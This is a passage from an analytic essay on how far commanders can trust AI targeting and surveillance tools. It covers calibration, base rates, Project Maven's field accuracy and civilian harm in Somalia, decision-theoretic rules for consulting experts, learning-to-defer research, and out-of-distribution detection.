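| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 10, or 6.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated tool would score zero. The Air Force program's gap was about 65 points.

The average error can hide the errors that matter most to a commander. In the table, the tool is most overconfident in the top band, where officers are most likely to act without checking. Errors in different conditions can also cancel out. Suppose half of the outputs marked 90 percent come from desert, where 98 percent are correct, and half come from snow, where 82 percent are correct. Overall, 90 percent are correct, so this band adds nothing to the average error, even though the tool is overconfident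 in snow. A commander fighting in winter therefore needs accuracy figures for winter conditions.

A tool can be well calibrated without being skillful. If one vehicle in a hundred is a missile launcher, a tool that gives every vehicle a 1 percent chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding launchers.

### How common the target is

Even when a tool's accuracy has been measured well, the chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the tool examines. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 vehicles for missile launchers. It flags 90 percent of the launchers (its hit rate) and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles (its false-alarm rate).

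| | 1% are launchers | 20% are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Launchers present** | 100 | 2,000 |
| **Launchers flagged** | 90 | 1,800 |
| **Other vehicles flagged** | 495 | 400 |
| **All flags** | 585 | 2,200 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | 15% | 82% |
| **Launchers missed** | 10 | 200 |

The tool has the same hit rate and false alarm rate in both columns. But when launchers are rare, the 5 percent of other vehicles that it wrongly flags far outnumber the real launchers, and more than five in six flags are wrong. An officer who hears "90 percent hit rate" and concludes that a flagged vehicle is 90 percent likely to be a launcher will overestimate that likelihood by a factor of six.

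Overall accuracy can be an even worse guide. In the first column, the tool classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 95 percent, but a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99 percent correctly.

A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration. A model trained where a fifth of the vehicles were launchers could correctly assign an 82 percent probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher. In a valley where only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, that probability should be 15 percent, even if the sensor, the weather and the launchers' appearance are unchanged. Nothing in the image would reveal the change. An intelligence officer who knows roughly how many launchers the enemy has nearby could supply the new base rate, which makes this one of the clearest uses of expert context.

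The tool is still useful when launchers are rare. It narrows 10,000 vehicles to 585 and keeps 90 of the 100 launchers, which is very helpful for deciding where to send a drone but a terrible basis for a strike. When launchers are common, a flag is more trustworthy, but the absence of a flag is less so. About one unflagged vehicle in 39 is a launcher in the second column, compared with about one in 940 in the first.

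### Identification, intent and forecasts

Pfaff accepts past accuracy as a reasonable basis for trusting a label such as "launcher" because someone with good enough footage can check it. This is on the condition that people do check the outputs and developers use the results to retrain and revalidate the model. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, favors restricted uses for a similar reason. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can then have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like.

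Being able to check an analysis makes it safer only if someone actually checks it. GZERO Media (2026) reported, citing Manson, that language models raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. If 20 people split 5,000 targets and spent a full twelve-hour shift only checking them, they would have less than three minutes for each. The check also needs to be independent, because running the same model on the same image again will mostly reproduce the same mistake.

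A correct identification can still lead to a bad decision. In his Airwars investigation, Shabibi describes the 2019 US raid in Barisha, Syria, on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and a better detector would not have prevented the mistake about who was in it and why they were there.

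Forecasts are harder still, and some are harder than others. Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions about people. Even weather forecasts, which draw on physics and an enormous amount of data, are reliable only about a week ahead. Someone forecasting uprisings has no physical laws and at most a few hundred past cases to work from. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that, apart from those based on physics, few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated.

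Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. After flipping a fair coin a thousand times, you can be very sure that the chance of heads is close to 50 percent, but you still can't predict the next flip. An enemy's choice of route is even harder to predict because the enemy is trying to be unpredictable, as players do in rock-paper-scissors.

Developers can make forecasts less misleading by changing how the tool presents them. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. The second would naturally lead a commander to ask whether "90 percent" means nine cases out of ten or 900 out of a thousand, and whether those countries resembled this one.

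### Past accuracy and Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff argues that past accuracy is a weak reason to trust a tool's plans or its judgments about intent. He criticizes "computational reliabilism," which justifies belief in a system's output by four indicators: testers have verified and validated the model, it is robust across circumstances, it has a history of success, and experts judge its assumptions adequate. He objects that in complex environments a good record offers little assurance about novel situations. He adds that a record of correct outputs doesn't show whether the process behind them is sound. The husky classifier, which had a good record, illustrates this second problem.

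He adds that an output can be true without being useful. For example, the oracle in the title of *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked the Persians. He attacked, and the prediction came true because he destroyed his own empire.

Pfaff's point that a failed plan may still have been the best one available applies to intelligence reports too. If an analyst reports that a supply depot is *likely* at some location and there is none, the analyst may still have been right that it was likely. But if a tool rates a hundred locations as likely depots and soldiers find only ten, something is wrong with the tool. Staffs can therefore measure the calibration of judgments they can't verify in advance, as long as they record them and eventually learn the answers. A track record is weak evidence here because staffs may have only a few comparable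 cases, the enemy adapts, and nobody may ever learn what the enemy intended, but a tool without one still deserves less trust.

Pfaff judges a headquarters, including its tools, by how well it fits its environment. He divides fit into three measures, which we can apply to his example of armored vehicles in the valley.

| Measure | What the staff would ask | Why it is hard to score |
|---|---|---|
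| **Representation** | Does the picture show the vehicles, the ground and the limits of the tool's knowledge, in useful detail? | The right amount of detail depends on the officer and the decision |
| **Inference** | Does "a feint" explain the spacing, radio signals and supply traffic better than the alternatives, and agree with what else is known? | A good deception also explains the evidence |
| **Adaptation** | Do the tool and staff reach good decisions, and revise them when new reports arrive? | The full result appears only after they act |

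These are sensible questions, especially the one about alternatives, which can stop a staff from settling on the first plausible explanation. But they are hard to turn into measurements. Pfaff concedes that a hypothesis's value for guiding action may be subjective, because it depends on how much risk the commander will accept. He also concedes that nobody can fully assess a decision before carrying it out, and that his metrics account only partially for fit. He settles for a "good-enough" fit, meaning a better fit than any competing hypothesis has, but a staff can't easily tell in the middle of a war whether it has that. The monograph sets no passing score and reports no trial of the measures.

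Even the easiest of these to measure has problems. Pfaff suggests measuring anomaly detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. In the launcher example, the same tool has an F1 score of 0.26 when launchers are rare and 0.86 when they are common.

A more serious worry is that the measures could penalize good but unorthodox plans and reward agreement with the commander. Pfaff wants hypotheses to be compatible with existing knowledge and doctrine. But he also admires General Grant's 1863 Vicksburg campaign, in which Grant abandoned his supply lines against the accepted principles of the time, and won. A tool that recommended Grant's plan would presumably have lost marks for coherence. Pfaff also endorses "cognitive resonance," which its inventors define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving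 preferences and expectations, so a tool could get full marks by agreeing with the commander. Pfaff warns that trust based on experience can reinforce people's biases, so he can't want this, but the definition allows it.

He also recommends rescoring every measure in each cycle and watching the trend, which amounts to keeping a track record after all. His measures are probably most useful as questions for a staff to argue over, alongside any available accuracy data.

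### Accuracy in the field

Public accuracy data on tools in military use are scarce and mostly old. The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report based on Pentagon data. Air Force Times repeated in 2026 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's book as saying that the first generation of models did worse, with accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10 percent.

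Computer vision has improved a lot since these figures were recorded, so 60 percent shouldn't be used as an estimate of how Maven performs today. The figures are also hard to interpret. A single percentage doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so a commander couldn't have used it to work out the chance that a given flag was right. It also doesn't show whether the analysts were fresh or at the end of a sixteen-hour day. Performance probably still falls steeply outside familiar conditions, as it also did in the Air Force test and in the Philippines.

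Comparable newer figures are not public. The introduction to the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) lists how well AI really performs on the battlefield among several matters that are largely hidden. The Pentagon may well have good internal data, but a commander who hasn't seen any for the current version of the software, on the relevant sensors and terrain, has no measured accuracy to rely on.

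### Maven and civilian harm in Somalia

Another approach is to look at what happened to civilians. Shabibi's November 2026 study for Airwars, also published by The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes in which civilians were reported killed or injured rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

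Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are explained by the greater number of strikes and 19 by more deaths per strike. The software could still be responsible for the additional strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because there were only roughly 9 such strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second.

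The larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the policy's. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Intercept (2025) had earlier reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles, without mentioning AI as a cause.

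Comparing strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules would be much more informative, but the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. According to Airwars, the first particular strikes for which Central Command publicly said machine learning had helped identify targets were part of a later operation. The 2026 article in The Intercept acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

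A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures don't support that claim, but they can't refute it either, because nobody knows how many people would have died under the looser rules without Maven.

Even the death toll is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, counting only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the local reporting as fair. US forces have confirmed five deaths, which is too few to compare the two periods.

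## Deciding whether to act, check or consult

A staff with patchy accuracy data can still estimate when a second opinion is worth the wait. In decision theory, an option's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, and the best option is the one with the smallest expected loss. A second opinion is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected loss, minus any loss caused by the delay. It is worth nothing if no possible answer would change the decision.

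### The threshold for striking

Suppose a tool flags a building as an enemy ammunition store. Let p be the calibrated probability that the building is a valid target. Suppose also that the command counts a wrongful strike as a loss of 100 and sparing a valid target as a loss of 10. These figures are invented for illustration.

If p is the probability that the target is valid, striking has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p) and holding fire has an expected loss of 10 × p. Striking is therefore better only if p exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. At that threshold there are, on average, ten valid targets for every wrong one, so the ten losses of 10 from holding fire equal the one loss of 100 from striking.

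The score on the screen is usually not p, because it covers only the question the tool was built to answer. A tool may give a 98 percent probability that this is the building in the target folder, but if there is a separate 5 percent chance that the folder is out of date, p is only about 0.93, and someone has to make that adjustment.

### What an expert's answer is worth

Now suppose the commander can ask an officer who knows the town. This expert catches 90 percent of wrong targets but also rejects 5 percent of valid ones.

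At p = 0.95, striking at once has an expected loss of 5. If the commander asks the expert and follows the answer, wrong targets that the expert misses add 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.5 to the expected loss, and valid targets that the expert rejects add 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.475. The total is 0.975, so asking is better if the delay adds less than about 4.

| p | Strike now | Hold fire | Ask, then decide | Value of asking, before delay |
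|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.91 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.975 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

At p = 0.999, asking the expert is worth nothing. Out of 100,000 such sites, 99,900 would be valid and 100 wrong. The expert would reject 4,995 of the valid sites and 90 of the wrong ones, so a rejected site would still be valid 98 percent of the time. That is above the 91 percent threshold for striking, so a commander who believed the numbers would strike anyway.

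With these figures, the expert can change the decision only when p is between about 0.51 and 0.994. Asking is most valuable near 0.91, where striking and holding fire look equally good. Below 0.91 the commander would hold fire without asking, so the expert mainly helps by identifying valid targets that the force would have spared.

Delay may be easier to judge as the chance that the target gets away. If a valid target that leaves counts as a loss of 10 and a wrong one that leaves counts as no loss, asking at p = 0.95 is the better choice unless the target has at least a 47 percent chance of leaving before the expert answers. A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, but a missile launcher may leave within minutes. It may also fire, and then the loss from sparing it could be far more than 10.

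The same calculation works for checking. Suppose another drone pass would catch half of the wrong targets and wrongly reject 2 percent of the valid ones, but its delay counts as a loss of 0.5, compared with 3 for the expert. At p = 0.95, the drone pass has a net value of about 1.8 and the expert about 1.0, so the less accurate check is the better choice. The drone pass loses this advantage if the main doubt is who uses the building, because another look at the roof might catch almost none of those errors.

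### Overconfidence and shared errors

Suppose the tool reports a probability of 0.999 but the true probability is 0.80. Striking then has an expected loss of 20. For a commander who knows the true probability and would otherwise hold fire, consulting an expert is worth 5.6, before subtracting any loss from delay. A commander who believes the tool would otherwise strike, so consulting the expert and following the answer would save 17.6.

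A commander who believes the tool has no reason to ask an expert. Even if the expert volunteers an objection, a commander who starts from the tool's overconfident 0.999 will calculate that the site is still 98 percent likely to be valid and strike anyway. This is a good reason to investigate the content of an objection ("that's a bakery") before including it in a calculation.

Asking an expert is also less useful when the expert makes the same mistakes as the tool. An outdated map, like the ones apparently involved in the Minab strike, would mislead both the tool and an expert who used it. If the expert misses every error the tool makes, asking is worth nothing, however good the expert's record is on other cases. If half of the wrong targets come from the shared map and the expert catches 90 percent of the rest, the value of asking at p = 0.95 falls from 4.0 to 1.8.

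Shared errors are also dangerous because a staff is reassured when the expert agrees with the tool. An independent expert's approval would raise p from 0.95 to about 0.994. If the expert misses all the same errors as the tool, approval leaves p at about 0.95, but a staff that assumes independence will believe it is about 0.994. Before asking, a staff should find out which records the expert will use and whether the expert has already seen the tool's answer.

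*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this double-counting mathematically. A common way of combining a person's answer with a model's treats their errors as independent. When both rely on the same evidence, the combined answer can become overconfident even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

The first test of the idea used 28,997 classifications of photographs by 145 people. Improving the model's calibration did not improve the combined human and model predictions, and the best-calibrated model never gave the best combination. In a second test, on skin lesions, the model saw images while a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. This time, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination. This supports choosing a second opinion for its different information as well as its accuracy,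 although a simulated human is only a rough stand-in for an expert.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Software can also select which cases to pass to a person. C. K. Chow gave the classic rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine gives no answer when the probability it assigns to the most likely answer falls below a threshold.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states that the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that if the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, a machine choosing between two answers should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. For the ammunition store, a fixed penalty of 2 for rejection would mean striking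 at a probability above 0.98, holding fire below 0.2 and asking in between.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule may not be optimal when the machine's probability estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A staff could similarly require a higher score for "headquarters" than for "tank" if the tool is more often overconfident about headquarters. Chow's rule works best for ambiguous cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, treats novelty, when a case is unlike anything in the training data, as a separate reason to reject.

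Another weakness is that the penalty for rejection is fixed, which treats the person who receives the case as equally good at everything. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which accounts for the person's weaknesses. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. They proved that the older approach is the special case of theirs in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

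Mozannar and Sontag developed a widely used way to train such a system in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Each training example contains an input (such as an image), the true answer, and an expert's answer. Developers train two functions together on these examples. A classifier answers the question, and a rejector decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. The ideal rejector asks the expert when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's confidence in its best answer.

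The rejector has to make this comparison before the expert sees the case, so it needs a model of the expert's errors. For a surveillance tool, the training data would be footage of a vehicle, what the analyst called it at the time, and later confirmation of what it was. If a headquarters keeps only the final, corrected label, developers can train a classifier but can't learn when the analyst tends to be wrong.

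Training the classifier and the rejector together lets a limited classifier concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can beat training the classifier first and adding the rejector afterward. But the classifier may be weaker on cases it was trained to hand over, which matters to a headquarters if the expert is asleep or the radio link fails.

The simplest version of the method also counts all errors equally, so it can give the wrong advice about strikes. In the ammunition example at p = 0.95, the expert is right in 94.75 percent of cases, while a tool that always answers "valid" is right in 95 percent. A system that maximizes accuracy would therefore never consult the expert, even though consulting removes four-fifths of the expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows some errors to count more than others, which any targeting system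 would need.

Learning to defer also assumes that either the machine or the human answers each case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts this with research that keeps the human as the final decision-maker. A commander makes the final decision, so the staff would use a rejector to choose which analyses need an expert and would still send every target to the commander. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability as a risk when a model and a person share a decision. A rejector that silently chose which cases got a second look would add to that risk.

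### Knowledge the system can't see

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rejector, the part of an AI system that decides when to defer to a human, must be able to tell where the human is better. They also prove that this is impossible in general when the human relies on information the system lacks.

Suppose an officer judges warehouses correctly 99 percent of the time in towns where they have served and 60 percent of the time elsewhere, and half the warehouses are in each group. A tool is right 85 percent of the time in both groups. If the rejector has no record of the officer's postings, it can use only the officer's average accuracy of 79.5 percent, so it never consults the officer and the team is right 85 percent of the time. Consulting the officer only about the familiar towns would raise that to 92 percent.

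Adding the officer's postings to the system would solve the problem in this example. But a staff can't list everything its people know, so experts also need a way to step in without waiting for the software to prompt them. The commander could also miss such knowledge, since it's hard to know that someone in the next tent once lived across the street from the target.

Another approach is to learn from results when to trust a human's or an AI's opinion. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, used algorithms that choose answers and gradually learn from rewards which ones work in which circumstances. Their indicator uses the facts of the case and both opinions to estimate the best answer, then marks each opinion as one to trust or distrust.

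They tested it on recorded decisions about speed dating, released defendants and colonoscopies, and report that rewards rose by 10 to 38 percent. In the colonoscopy data, a correct diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so the maximum score was 8,619. The doctors scored 5,229 alone and 5,979 with AI advice, while the AI alone scored 6,303. The best version of the indicator scored 7,858.

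That is a large improvement, but it depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. A decision-tree version scored only 4,380 on the colonoscopies, worse than the unaided doctors, yet it was the best version on the defendant data. There were also only 504 lesions, so each came up about 17 times on average, and some of the gain may have come from repetition. The method needs prompt, accurate feedback after each decision, but a headquarters may wait months to learn whether a strike hit the right building, or may never learn. Henrique and Santos also did not test the method with people making live decisions.

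### Experts under load

The expert in the example always catches 90 percent of wrong targets, but real experts get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If fatigue cut the targeting expert's catch rate to 60 percent and raised wrongful rejections to 15 percent, the value of asking at p = 0.95 would drop from 4.0 to 1.6.

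Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy changes during a session and tracks recent results. With simulated experts based on the records of three real image annotators, the system raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. Removing the feedback on recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points when the expert followed the usual pattern. A headquarters might therefore get much of the benefit from knowing when in a shift its analysts do worse, though feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

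Asking an expert questions can cause fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a human whose accuracy first improves with practice and then declines with each additional case. Their system beat earlier methods in simulations by accounting for how each request would affect later answers. They mention a radiologist who made a critical error after reading 162 cases in a day, compared with a typical workload of 50.

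Each question put to the expert also delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best threshold for asking depends on how many cases are already waiting. If one request occupies the expert for an hour and four other requests each lose 1 point from that wait, the total loss of 4 points cancels almost the whole value of asking about the ammunition store. A commander who follows a fixed rule such as "ask whenever the score is below 0.98" will therefore ask too often during an offensive, when many requests are waiting.

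Their work also shows why a system can fail to learn from experience. When the system accepts the tool's answer, nobody finds out whether that answer was right. After a few lucky early results, the system may rate the tool as reliable, stop consulting experts, and never discover the mistake. Their algorithm guards against this by assuming that the tool's accuracy is near the low end of the plausible range until experts have reviewed enough cases. A staff could get similar protection by regularly sending experts some cases that look certain, which would also help reveal a tool that reports 0.999 when it should report 0.80.

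The selection of cases affects people's accuracy too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly classified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies when the two types were equally common, but 62 percent when 90 percent of the images were smooth. They did worse on whichever type was more common.

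Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix of answers, so they began to doubt a long run of identical ones. An analyst who has cleared 20 civilian trucks in a row might likewise be too quick to suspect the next one. The participants weren't experts and received no feedback, and other research has found the opposite problem, that people overlook rare targets. Still, an expert's accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases may not hold for the unusual mix that a deferral system sends. Telling experts how the system chose the cases would be an easy precaution.

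### Too few cases

Estimating an expert's error rates requires good records, and targeting produces few. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) got close to the best achievable performance with about 50 labeled answers per expert. But it tested image classification tasks with known answers, and its method relies on experts treating similar cases consistently.

If one flagged site in 20 is wrong, a record of 50 answers would contain two or three wrong targets. A staff would need about 1,000 verified cases to find 50 wrong targets. Even then, an expert who caught 45 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 79 to 96 percent.

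The decision to ask doesn't require a very precise estimate of the catch rate. At p = 0.95, a catch rate of 79 percent makes asking worth 3.5, and a rate of 96 percent makes it worth 4.3. Mistakes about p, or about whether the expert shares the tool's errors, matter much more, so a staff with little time for analysis should spend it on those two questions.

The shortage gets worse if each expert needs a separate record. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) gave three groups of human annotators different areas of expertise, and its algorithm learned to send images to more suitable groups. A headquarters with few cases would do better to start from what it already knows about its experts, such as where they served and which equipment they have worked on. Old records can also mislead when the enemy changes its habits or an expert leaves.

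### Invented losses and the duty to verify

Nobody can measure the loss from a wrongful strike, so the figure of 100 is an assumption. The table shows whether the advice changes when that figure does, keeping the loss from sparing a valid target at 10 and using the original expert.

| Loss from a wrongful strike | Without an expert, strike above | An answer could change the decision when p is | Value of asking at p = 0.95 |
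|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.34–0.989 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.51–0.994 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.84–0.999 | 6.5 |

Without an expert, at p = 0.95, an officer who uses 50 would strike and one who uses 500 would hold fire. But both should consult one if the loss from the delay is less than 1.8. So people who disagree strongly about the losses can often agree to consult.

Some methods avoid setting these costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of cases a system may reject, then looks for the best classification performance within those limits. A headquarters could similarly reserve its experts for a fixed number of cases a day. That is easy to plan, but the limit would reflect how many experts are available, and on some days many more targets will be doubtful than the limit allows.

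A deeper objection is that the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and they may not trade this duty for speed. The conflict is clearest at p = 0.999, where asking has no value under the calculation. In 1,000 such strikes without asking, the force would expect to hit one wrong target. The expert would probably catch that error, but would also reject about 50 valid targets. Asking would be worthwhile only if a wrongful strike counted as more than 55 times as bad as sparing a valid target. Someone who would still ask may use a higher ratio, or may deny that any number of missed targets can justify skipping a feasible check.

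The calculation can't settle that disagreement, because it takes the losses as given. Deciding what is feasible requires weighing time and risk, but a low calculated value for asking an expert doesn't by itself release anyone from the duty. It is safer to use the method to add checks beyond the required ones and to set priorities. If twelve sites need an expert's view and the expert has time for four, the method can help the staff choose which four go first, while the other eight wait.

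## How a tool can detect that it is out of its depth

A tool that reports a probability of 0.999 when the true figure is 0.80 gives a commander no reason to ask an expert. It would help if the tool could detect when it is unreliable and either lower the probability it reports or stop answering.

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from a US national laboratory, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, as when a blurry picture may fit a launcher and a fuel truck equally well, however much the model has learned about both. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as a type of launcher missing from its training data. A tool that is out of its depth has epistemic uncertainty, which is harder to measure because developers have no examples of what they left out. Out-of-distribution detection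 is the attempt to identify inputs unlike the training data.

### Low confidence

The simplest method uses the classifier's output. For each image, the classifier computes a raw score for each of its labels. The softmax formula then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1 by dividing e^score for each label by the sum of e^score over all labels. Raw scores of 4 for "launcher," 3 for "fuel truck" and 0 for "bus" become 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The software uses the largest share as its confidence and, following Chow's rule, sends low-confidence images to an analyst.

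This can catch ambiguous images, but softmax only compares the known labels with one another. Raw scores of −6, −7 and −10 also give 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, even though the image now matches every label far less well. If a tool has no label for mobile cranes, it may call a crane a launcher with high confidence because the crane looks even less like a bus. If the tool doesn't draw a box around the crane, there is no confidence score to check.

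*AOE* (2026) reports results for this method on standard sets of small photographs. The measure used, AUROC, is how often a random unfamiliar image receives lower confidence than a random familiar one, with 50 percent equivalent to guessing and 100 percent meaning perfect separation. With ten familiar categories, the method scored about 88 percent when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones and 91 percent when they were very different. With a hundred categories, the scores were 80 and 78 percent, respectively.

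Bad weather is a harder test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image models to label satellite and aerial scenes, then degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur.

| Average accuracy | Clear images | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud** | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| **Sensor noise** | 84% | 15% | 8% |
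| **Motion blur** | 84% | 66% | 47% |

The models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy, so almost all of them became overconfident. The researchers tried discarding the 10 percent of answers with the lowest confidence. This made the remaining answers more accurate on clear images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the images became more damaged. A rule such as "send the doubtful cases to an analyst" would therefore have failed on the most damaged images, where the analyst was most needed.

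Recalibrating the models beforehand didn't help. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the raw scores by one number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a set of test images. Lehmann and colleagues chose that number using clear images, as a developer without cloudy ones would have to. Under moderate cloud, the average calibration error of the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

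### Disagreement among models

A developer can also train several models on the same task, starting each from different random settings or giving each different data. Each model classifies the same image, and the software reports their average and how much they disagree. Suppose five models give "launcher" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20. The average is 0.59, but the wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image. If all five gave 0.59, the image itself would more likely be ambiguous, a difference that a single model's confidence can't show.

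The method fails when the models all make the same mistake, which can also happen with a tool and an expert. If none of the models was trained on images of snow, they may all misidentify a snow-covered bus in the same way. Running several models also multiplies the computing needed, which matters on a small drone.

Lehmann and colleagues tested groups of five classifiers and found that they only partly reduced overconfidence under moderate cloud. For one model, Prithvi, the group lowered calibration error by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. This was a fairly weak form of the method because all five classifiers in a group relied on the same image model, which gave them the same distorted description of the scene. Disagreement between fully separate models might be more useful.

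The researchers also tried a Gaussian-process classifier, which uses a range of functions that could fit the training data instead of just one. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A headquarters that expects mostly clear weather might reasonably decide against using it.

### Distance from the training data

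Before a neural network labels an image, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. Developers can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them. The software raises a warning if that distance is larger than, say, 99 percent of the distances measured for familiar images.

One method measures the distance from the new image to the nearest stored images. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the new image is from the center of a group, relative to how much the group normally varies in each direction. It is the square root of (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where x is the new image's list of features, μ is the group's average and Σ is a table of the group's variation. Real features are rarely as easy to interpret as length and width, but those two show how the measure works. If the trucks in a group typically vary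 by 2 meters in length but only 0.1 meters in width, a truck 1 meter longer than average is half a unit away, while one 1 meter wider than average is ten units away.

This method can flag the crane as unlike anything in the training data, even when the classifier labels it a launcher with high confidence. But the network learned features that separate its training labels, and it may have discarded the detail that makes a new object different. If color never helped distinguish launchers from buses, the method may treat a vehicle in an unfamiliar color as normal.

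Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested six detectors on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and then ran them on the same kinds of scenes from another. The accuracy of the smallest classifier fell from 98 to 84 percent. Mahalanobis distance separated the two collections best, but its AUROC was only 77 percent. On a set of small photographs in *CORE* (2026), the same method averaged 66 percent, compared with 82 for the nearest-neighbor version and 78 for the simple confidence method. A good result on one set of images is therefore weak evidence about which detector to install in a surveillance tool.

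Detection depends heavily on how different the unfamiliar images are from the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a more recent method, which uses a model trained on both images and text. The last column of the table shows how many images of one group a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95 percent of the other group correctly.

| Source | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Wrong side |
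|---|---|---|---|---|
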